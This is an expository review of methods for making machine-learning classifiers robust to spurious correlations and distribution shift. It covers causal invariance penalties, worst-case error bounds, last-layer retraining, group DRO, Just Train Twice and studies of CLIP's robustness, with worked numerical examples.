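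We can reuse the earlier symptom, which appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, with two age groups instead of two clinics. If 10% of young patients and 50% of old patients are sick, the probability that a patient with the symptom is sick is 0.5 for the young and 0.9 for the old. A model that ignores age, trained in a clinic with equal numbers of young and old patients, learns the average for patients with the symptom, which is 0.79. In a clinic where 90% of patients are young, the correct average is 0.59, so the model's estimate is too high. A model that includes age still has the right probabilities, 0.5 and 0.9.

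Blaas and colleagues prove this for any shift in the patients' ages that doesn't change how age affects the disease or how age and disease together affect the test. A model trained to be invariant to age would generally not be robust in this setting, because age affects the probability of disease.

If age and disease are correlated only through a third factor, and that correlation changes, the advice on which variables to include can reverse. In a simulation of this case, neither the model with the extra variable nor the one without it was robust, and an invariance method did slightly better. Whether a variable belongs in the model may therefore depend on an arrow in the causal graph.

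The practical gain from explicit causal knowledge may be small. One study trained a network on 21,837 ECG recordings and raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model improved the results slightly for some heart conditions, though not consistently, and didn't lower the AUROC.

### Choosing the right penalty

The direction of causation also determines how to train a model to ignore something. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same when a variable Z changes and everything else that Z doesn't affect stays as it is. If X(z) is the text that someone would have written had Z been z, the requirement is

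f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody can observe both versions of a text, so this condition is impossible to check directly. But it implies a statistical independence that we can check in ordinary data, provided that the data record Z:

- If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links Z to the label, the prediction must be independent of Z overall.
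- If the text causes the label, and the link comes only from which examples entered the dataset, the prediction must again be independent of Z among examples with the same label. This case also requires that Z tell us nothing about the label beyond the link.

Suppose that film reviewers' opinions cause what they write, and that 70% of comedies but only 30% of horror films get good ratings. A model that predicted ratings perfectly would match these percentages, so its predictions would depend on genre overall. Penalizing this overall dependence would push the model away from correct predictions, but penalizing dependence on genre only among reviews with the same rating would not, because a perfect model's predictions don't vary with genre once the rating is fixed.

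Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one task, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, so the text caused the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product had a "clothing" tag, so the product's category affected the text. They made positive sentiment agree with the label in 30% of the training examples and varied this share in the test data.

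The ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply as the share rose. In the helpfulness task, it was worse than guessing when the share reached 80%. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made the model most robust but somewhat reduced its accuracy under the training conditions. In the clothing-tag task, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives than it was with no penalty.

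This approach needs data from only one environment, unlike IRM, but it needs a record of Z and a correct belief about the causal direction. The independence condition is also weaker than counterfactual invariance, so a model can satisfy it and still depend on Z. The guarantee for new environments assumes that each label stays as common as it was in training, which is often false in medicine.

### Deriving the penalty from a graph

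Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this idea to data with several spurious attributes at once. They distinguish attributes that are independent of the label, are caused by it, share a common cause with it, or correlate with it because of how people selected the data. Each of these four relations implies different independences between the attribute and the true causes of the label.

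"Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that no single independence condition is right for all four kinds of relation between an attribute and the label. An algorithm that always enforces the same condition must fail on some kind of dataset, which may partly explain why methods that do well on one benchmark often do badly on another. In the paper's method, CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and the algorithm applies the corresponding penalty.

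One of their experiments isolates the value of getting the condition right. In small NORB, a collection of pictures of toys, they made the lighting depend on the category of the toy and changed this relation in the test environment. The causal graph implies that the learned features should be independent of lighting among pictures with the same category and the same environment. They compared this with three other conditions:

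| Features should be independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and environment | 85.4% |

Ordinary training scored 65.5% and IRM 66.7%. Even the least suitable condition helped at its best setting, but accuracy with the wrong conditions fell below 40% as the penalty increased. The environment matters here because each environment contained different toys. On coloured MNIST, where all the environments use the same digits, leaving the environment out made little difference (69.7% against 70.4%).

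CACM also outperformed the other methods when two attributes shifted together, but the task remained hard. With digits that changed in both colour and rotation, it scored 54.1%, compared with 25.2% for ordinary training and 49.3% for the next best method.

These comparisons favour CACM because it received information about the attributes that most of the other methods lacked. Kaur and colleagues also chose the settings for all methods using validation data that resembled the test environment, which a developer usually wouldn't have. The comparison between the four conditions is more convincing, since all four used the same attribute. But users generally can't work out the relation between attribute and label from the data, so they have to know it already. CACM also can't remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

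### Bounding the error in a new environment

A causal graph can also help to estimate how badly a given predictor could do. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from a graph in which the user marks the mechanisms that may differ between each training environment and the new one. Their method then searches all causal models that fit both the graph and the training data for the one in which the predictor has the highest error. That error is an upper bound on the predictor's error at deployment, and no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions.

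One of their examples has ten binary causes, C1 to C10. The label says whether an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden disturbance flips it 20% of the time. A variable W records the disturbance, reliably in the training environments but no better than a coin toss in the new one. A variable Z copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. They report these errors for three predictors:

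| Predictor uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| All causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first predictor relies on W and fails when W changes. The causal predictor is stable, but its error can't fall below 20% because it has no information about the disturbance. Z, an effect of the label, is the best choice for the new environment because the mechanism that produces it stays the same. In the worst environment the graph allows, the first predictor's error rises to about 90%, while the error from predicting with Z is still about 5%.

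This doesn't contradict the worst-case guarantee for causal parents, which covers arbitrary interventions on every input. Here the user has ruled out an intervention on Z, which makes a better predictor possible.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also use their search to train a classifier. They find the worst environment for the current classifier, generate data from it, retrain on all the data generated so far, and repeat until the worst-case error stops rising. On coloured MNIST, with colour marked as the mechanism that may change, they estimate these worst-case errors:

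| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Their method | about 25% |
| Trained on grey images | 25% |

A quarter of the labels are flipped, so the last two rows match the best possible result. Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't like for like, because only their method was given the information that colour could change. Someone with that information could also have turned the pictures grey. The method is more useful when the unstable part is harder to remove by hand, but its bound depends on the graph. Wrongly marking a mechanism as stable could make the bound far too optimistic.

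### Learning when to use a spurious feature

All of these methods except the estimation of a bound settle on one predictor before deployment. Zuo and Wang propose to choose the inputs separately for each new environment, using unlabelled data from it. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), works in four steps:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using all the training data.
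2. Summarize the inputs in each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Measure each predictor's error in each training environment, and learn a rule that uses the summary to pick the predictor with the lowest error.
4. At deployment, compute the same summary from unlabelled examples and apply the rule.

In their example with the missing cause, adding noise with variance 4 to X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and weakens its correlation with C2 from −0.58 to −0.38. A predictor can be trained to drop X when these changes appear. This doesn't require knowing which inputs are causes, but some of the training environments must contain a disturbance that makes X harmful to prediction.

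They tested EACS on 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as inputs. The contextual model in the table below lets every weight vary with the summary, instead of only choosing the inputs:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual model | 30.37 |
| EACS | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
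| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Anchor regression nearly matched least squares because tuning set γ to 1 every time. Invariant causal prediction never found any causes, so it predicted the same value for every hour. EACS had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual model had about 13% less.

On census data, where the task was to predict income in new states, the two adaptive methods had almost the same error (0.6140 for EACS and 0.6134 for the contextual model). Least squares had a slightly higher error of 0.6165, and the differences were small compared with the variation between groups of states. EACS was safer when the researchers replaced the learned summary with a simple fixed one. That change nearly doubled the contextual model's average error, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

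Some shifts change the observed inputs identically but require opposite decisions about whether to keep an input in the model. Adding noise of variance 4 to either C1 or X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and changes nothing else about the distribution of the observed inputs, C2 and X. But the earlier table shows that X should stay in the model if C1 has changed (2.5 against 6) and be removed if X itself has changed (2.5 against 2). A rise in the average of C1 and an equal rise in the average of X are just as hard to tell apart.

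Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both cases, and the contextual model has the same limitation. Suppose X is a laboratory measurement that reflects an unrecorded aspect of patients' health. If its average rises at a new hospital, the patients there may be different, or the laboratory may calibrate its equipment differently. Someone who knows how the laboratory works may be able to tell which, and labels for a few of the new hospital's patients could also help.

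## Can a model trained by association be repaired with a little extra information?

A network that labels a cow on sand as a camel may never have learned to detect the cow's shape, or it may detect the shape but give it too little weight in the final decision. The second problem is much easier to correct.

In most classifiers, the layers before the last turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. Suppose the list has two numbers, one for the animal with strength 1 and one for the background with strength 2. In the earlier calculation, where the background matched the label in 95% of training examples, the best rule correctly classified 98% of animals on their usual background and 28% of those on the other background. If we refit only the weights, using examples where the background matches half the time, the best weight on the background is zero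 and accuracy is 84% on either background. But if the network computes only the background number, no choice of weights will beat guessing on those examples.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
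2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set with equally many examples from every group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Their main test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures also used in several of the earlier experiments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on water and half are on land.

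Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on about 500 validation pictures. Each picture had 2,048 features, so they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The original networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% across eight training configurations. After refitting, it ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. The networks seem to have differed mainly in how much weight they gave the bird, rather than in whether they could detect it.

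### Had the network learned the stable feature?

A more direct check is to remove the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on birds with their usual backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. A network trained entirely on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

However, these networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they didn't learn about birds from Waterbirds alone. Refitting only the last layer of the ImageNet network on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Without ImageNet, ordinary training followed by refitting reached only 53.9%, not much better than guessing. Waterbirds probably has too few pictures for a network to learn good features from scratch.

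CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, gives better evidence about ordinary training. The task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are only 1% of the data. A network trained from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and refitting raised it to 85.0%.

Coloured digits show how the repair depends on the strength of the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted digits into five classes, gave each class a usual colour, and trained small networks from scratch. They then refitted the last layer on randomly coloured digits:

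| Training digits with the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The network scored 94.5% when trained with no correlation. With a 95% correlation in training, refitting closes nearly all of the gap to that score, so the problem was mostly in the weights that refitting changed. With a 100% correlation, a gap of 17 points remains after refitting, which suggests that the network learned the digits' shapes less well.

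The repair fails when the stable feature is much harder to learn and the shortcut always predicts the label in training. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, treating the vehicle as the stable feature. When the digit always matched the label, the refitted network did about as well as a refitted network trained on the digits alone, which scored 61.4%, so it had learned almost nothing useful about vehicles. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, the refitted network nearly matched one trained without the digits.

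Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested this on new environments in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained networks normally on DomainBed datasets, then refitted the last layer with labelled examples that included some from the test environment. The results were about 10–15% better than those of the best existing methods. They usually about matched those from training the whole network on every environment, though they were about 5% worse in a few. Refitting on the pretrained features alone did not work reliably, so training on the task's own data had helped.

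Rosenfeld and colleagues call this refitting "cheating", because a developer normally has no labels from the new environment. They conclude that ordinary training may already learn good enough features, and the harder problem is combining them robustly. Their own method requires only a record of which environment each training example came from. It rescales the features so that every training environment has the same averages, variances and covariances, and then fits one linear classifier. In their tests, it did at least as well as earlier methods.

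### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes training itself. Sagawa and colleagues choose the model's weights θ to minimize

max over groups g of R_g(θ),

where R_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight, which grows exponentially with the group's loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1. With a step size of 1, the weights are multiplied by e^0.1 and e^1, and after rescaling they are 0.29 and 0.71. The next update to the model then mostly helps the second group.

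Group DRO alone isn't enough for a large network, because the network can fit every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the algorithm has no worst group to improve. With the usual settings, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On CelebA, both scored 41.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO scored 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. Ordinary training could no longer fit every example, and errors in the rare groups raised the average loss least.

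They also added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group, because small groups are easier to memorize. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 0.03 to that of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so the model has to fit those waterbirds more closely. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 88.0% for weighting groups in proportion to their rarity and 63.7% for ordinary training.

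### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), avoids this by using the mistakes of a first model:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early so that it doesn't memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on data in which those examples appear many times.

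The table combines the group sizes in Waterbirds with statistics that Liu and colleagues report, which let us estimate what the first model got wrong:

| Group | Training pictures | Estimated errors of the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |

Repeating each error 50 times, for example, would lower the share of pictures with the usual background from 95% to about 65%. More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, where the background isn't misleading. Liu and colleagues suspect the model misses them because waterbirds are rare overall. Repeating them still helps, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

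Like LfF, JTT assumes that the examples a limited model gets wrong are ones where a shortcut fails. They may instead be mislabelled or difficult, and the training data don't show which.

### Who identifies the spurious feature?

All three repairs use group labels somewhere. The accuracies below come from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second:

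| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| JTT | None | To choose settings | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Last-layer refitting | None | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Every example | To choose settings | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |

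JTT depends on the validation labels. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. But it doesn't need many labels, since it still reached 86.9% with 119 validation pictures and 76.0% with half as many.

Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows the role of this information. They also trained networks to predict the background in Waterbirds, which makes the bird the spurious feature. If every training bird has its usual background, the two tasks have the same pictures in the same two classes. The networks had worst-group accuracies of 38.4% on the bird task and 36.1% on the background task. When the researchers removed the spurious feature from the test pictures, these rose to 94% and 92.7%.

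Ordinary training had therefore encoded both the bird and the background well enough for a classifier to use either. A new last layer could turn such a network into a bird classifier or a background classifier, depending on how someone labels the balanced sample. These repairs support a fairly strong claim about what association can learn, but they don't resolve the ambiguity of pooled data. A person does that by deciding what the labels mean and which feature to balance.

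### Scarce and biased validation data

That decision is unusually easy to act on with Waterbirds, because its validation set contains plenty of the rare combinations. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder if the validation data were as skewed as the training data. A random sample of about 1,200 training pictures, roughly the size of the validation set, would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one more correct answer would raise the accuracy on that group by seven points.

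Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested repairs under these harder conditions. They used small training and validation sets from artificial and real images, with a very strong spurious correlation in both. They made two versions of each dataset and distributed the spurious feature symmetrically across the classes in only one of them.

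They compared group DRO and last-layer refitting with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, and removes that component from every example.
- RR-ClArC keeps the component but penalizes the network for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates slightly altered images that would change the model's prediction, and adds such images to the training data.

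All of these except CFKD need group labels, so Delzer and Bender tested each of the others twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from a method called SpRAy. SpRAy marks the parts of each image that influenced the prediction and groups images with similar patterns. A person can then recognise, say, a group where the network relied on a watermark instead of a face.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also had too few rare examples to choose models and settings reliably.

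These conditions are closer to medical practice than those of the standard benchmarks, but the ranking calls for some caution, partly because Bender was first author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training. CFKD needs outside knowledge too, because an altered image is useful for training only if it has the right label.

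The best repair also varies between datasets. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a model to choose among ordinary training, group DRO, two ways of resampling, and logit adjustment, which encourages larger margins for rare groups. The model learned from many artificial datasets with different mixtures of shifts, and it bases its choice on properties such as a dataset's size and the strength of its spurious correlation. On unseen tasks, its choices gave a lower worst-group error than always using any one of the five methods. But most of the experiments required labels for the suspected spurious feature, and Jiang and Teney don't guarantee good choices for shifts unlike those in the model's training data.

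### How balanced must the data be?

Collecting equal numbers of examples from every group can be expensive. Pan, Wang and colleagues studied whether it is necessary in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026). They extended the two-feature model from the start of this section to unequal classes and to correlations that differ between classes. They gave both features a strength of about 1.41, calculated the best linear rule for 117,649 splits of the training data among the four groups, and tested each rule on balanced data.

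Equal groups gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the splits came close, with at least 91.8%. No split can beat equal groups in this calculation, because the best rule for balanced data is by definition the most accurate on balanced test data.

This measure averages over the groups, however, and the worst group is more sensitive. Applying the same model to equally common classes gives:

| Training examples with the usual background | Average accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
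|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 75% | 91.1% | 87.1% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

Going from 95% to 75% recovers most of the lost accuracy, both on average and in the worst group. Going from 60% to 50% adds almost nothing to average accuracy but still raises worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points.

Pan and colleagues also derive which change in the group shares would raise average accuracy fastest from a given starting point. That change doesn't always bring the shares closer to equal. From some starting points in their image and text experiments, following the calculated direction worked better than moving towards balance. The calculation needs an estimate of how clearly each feature separates its two values, so someone still has to name the features and label examples of them.

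### Unknown and multiple spurious features

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even JTT requires practitioners to know about the spurious correlation, and say that this may be difficult in real applications. But approximate knowledge can help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick worked as a substitute because it is closely related to gender, and a developer who had never suspected gender might not have thought to record lipstick.

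Repairing one shortcut can also make another worse. Suppose the two-feature example from the start of this section also has a watermark, as clear as the background and just as strongly correlated with the label. The background and watermark are independent among examples with the same label. We can calculate the best linear rule for the original data, for data balanced only by background, and for data balanced by both features:

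| Misleading features | Original data | Balanced by background | Balanced by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98% | 84% |
| Background only | 78% | 98% | 84% |
| Watermark only | 78% | 28% | 84% |
| Both | 15% | 28% | 84% |

Originally, when either the background or the watermark misleads, the other partly compensates. Once the background stops predicting the label, the rule puts more weight on the watermark, and accuracy on examples where only the watermark misleads falls from 78% to 28%. Someone who checked only the four groups defined by label and background would see about 95% accuracy in each and might consider the model repaired.

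Balancing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. With two classes, Sagawa and colleagues' five attributes make 64 groups, and ten attributes would make 2,048. The Waterbirds training set would then have an average of just over two pictures per group. Many groups would probably be empty, and a balanced sample can't include a combination that has no pictures.

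## Do larger models and broader data remove the problem?

Balancing ten attributes by hand is impractical, but data from enough different places might balance many of them at once. Pictures from thousands of photographers show cows on pasture, on beaches and in streets, so the background predicts the animal less reliably than in a single collection. The case for scale is that ordinary training on such data may work like training across many environments, even if nobody names a spurious feature or records where each picture came from.

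The two-feature model shows when this works. Let the stable feature have strength 1 everywhere, and let the strength of the spurious feature vary between sources, with mean m and variance τ². Both features again have noise with variance 1. If we pool the sources and fit a linear rule by least squares, the weight on the spurious feature, divided by the weight on the stable one, is

m/(1 + τ²).

Variation between sources therefore works like extra noise in the spurious feature. It reduces the weight, but only a mean of zero removes it. The last column below gives the rule's accuracy in a new environment where the spurious strength is −2:

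| Spurious strengths in the sources | Mean | Variance | Relative weight on the spurious feature | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in every source | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 in half, 3 in half | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| −1 in half, 5 in half | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 72% |
| −2 in half, 2 in half | 0 | 4 | 0 | 84% |

The number of sources doesn't appear in the formula, so if all the sources share the same correlation, training on a thousand of them gives the same rule as training on one. Ordinary training also needs more from the data than invariance-based methods do. If the correlation has a strength of 1 in some sources and 3 in others, comparing the sources shows that the feature is unstable, but pooled training still gives it as much weight as the stable feature.

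A flexible network could fail even in the last row. If it can recognise the source, it can use the spurious feature in one direction for half the data and in the opposite direction for the rest. This is realistic, since the X-ray networks identified the hospital almost perfectly. Pooled training will ignore the spurious feature only if that feature and any traces of the source together add no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide.

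Scale can also help by supplying more of the rare combinations. A dataset a thousand times larger than Waterbirds, with the same proportions, would have 56,000 waterbirds on land instead of 56, probably including many that are hard to identify. This may be enough if the bird's appearance determines the label, but not for the pneumonia X-rays, which often leave the diagnosis in doubt.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

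The best-studied test of the argument is CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learns to match each picture with its caption. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples of the task.

CLIP kept its accuracy under several shifts that had defeated earlier models. On ImageNetV2, a remake of ImageNet's test set, most ImageNet models lost 12 points and CLIP lost 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why. They measured effective robustness, which builds on the accuracy-on-the-line pattern:

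ρ(f) = (accuracy of f on the new data) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet).

The function β gives the accuracy we would expect on the new data from an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. A positive ρ means the model does better after the shift than we would expect from its ImageNet accuracy.

They considered five explanations and found evidence against four:

- **Amount of data.** Earlier studies had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
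- **Captions during training.** Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary class labels, using the same pictures. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.
- **Phrases used for classification.** In over a hundred experiments, changing the phrases raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
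- **The matching objective.** Several similar objectives produced little or no effective robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet.

A further experiment supported the remaining explanation, the choice of training pictures. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on about 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on a language model.

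Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are evidence that the distribution matters, but they didn't vary diversity on its own. Training on web pictures could have helped by breaking accidental correlations, or because some of those pictures resembled the ones in the tests.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

The second possibility is easiest to see with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet has very few sketches, but the web has many. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with captions, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on the sketches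 least like anything in LAION and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tested how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on training pictures that closely resemble the test sketches. It combined ImageNet with about 200 million LAION pictures. For each test sketch, it found the most similar ImageNet picture and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a training set that resembled the test no more closely than ImageNet does. When CLIP was retrained on this set, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have scored about 14%, so the paper concluded that near-matches couldn't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

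However, removing the near-matches left many other sketches in the data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the training set could still include sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove every image in that style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to estimate that at least 6.4% of an earlier filtered training set still consisted of renditions.

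They then selected 57 million natural pictures, mostly photographs, and trained CLIP on these alone. For comparison, they trained it on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the tests:

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
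| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The ratio between the first and last rows stayed at about 0.4 for most rendition tests as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, say that this directly challenges its interpretation.

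Models trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures. Broad data seem to have helped mainly by including the test style in training.

This helps a developer who can collect pictures of every style the model will be used on, but it doesn't help with styles nobody collected. The experiment also concerns kinds of picture missing from the training data, rather than a feature whose relation to the label changes, so it can't show whether broad data reduce reliance on backgrounds.

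### Animals against unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested backgrounds directly in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They point out that earlier tests usually targeted spurious features learned by ImageNet models, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has photographs of 45 kinds of animal against common backgrounds and unusual ones. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the photographs, gives the example of polar bears on grass.

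CLIP models of different designs, trained on different data, all did worse on the unusual backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a gap of more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study. For two large models, the gaps were about 10 and 6 points. Wang and colleagues found that the same backgrounds had little influence on ImageNet models and gave a theoretical argument that CLIP's objective can't provide extra robustness. They also found that larger models and better training data still helped.

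The comparison with ImageNet models needs some caution because the researchers used CLIP's accuracy to divide the pictures into easy and hard sets, which tends to make CLIP look worse, just as the older tests did to ImageNet models. The ranking was reversed on *FOCUS* (2021), a test with unusual weather, places and times of day. Of the models tested, CLIP had the smallest gap between common and uncommon settings, at 21.6 points, and a ResNet had the largest, at 29.8.

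It is also unclear how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined one CLIP model's mistakes. They divided each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from the model, and measured how much the match with the predicted label weakened. If the important regions lay mostly in the background, they counted the mistake as background-driven.

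The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven mistakes made up 6.23% for the easy pictures and 7.26% for the hard ones. If these are shares of the mistakes, as seems likely judging by the other figures, the background misled the model on about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point difference explains only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

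This method may miss some of the background's influence, since snow or grass could tip the choice between two similar species even when the network relies mostly on the animal. Agarwal and colleagues also edited pictures of 33 kinds of object, placing each object in 20 settings. The model's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, though it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing program may have distorted some objects, but such a large average drop suggests that backgrounds matter. CounterAnimal is probably better evidence that CLIP has trouble with certain pictures than evidence of how often the background is the cause.

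### Correlations that broad data share

Some correlations are common throughout the web because they are common in the world. Photographers usually find waterbirds near water, so collecting photos from more photographers won't remove that correlation. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

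*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives indirect evidence that different models are vulnerable to the same spurious correlations. It measured how much each model's accuracy on each class fell when the usual spurious features were weak or absent. Across 89 models, these drops had an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. Shared correlations in the models' training data could explain this, but some classes may also be harder to recognise without their usual context.

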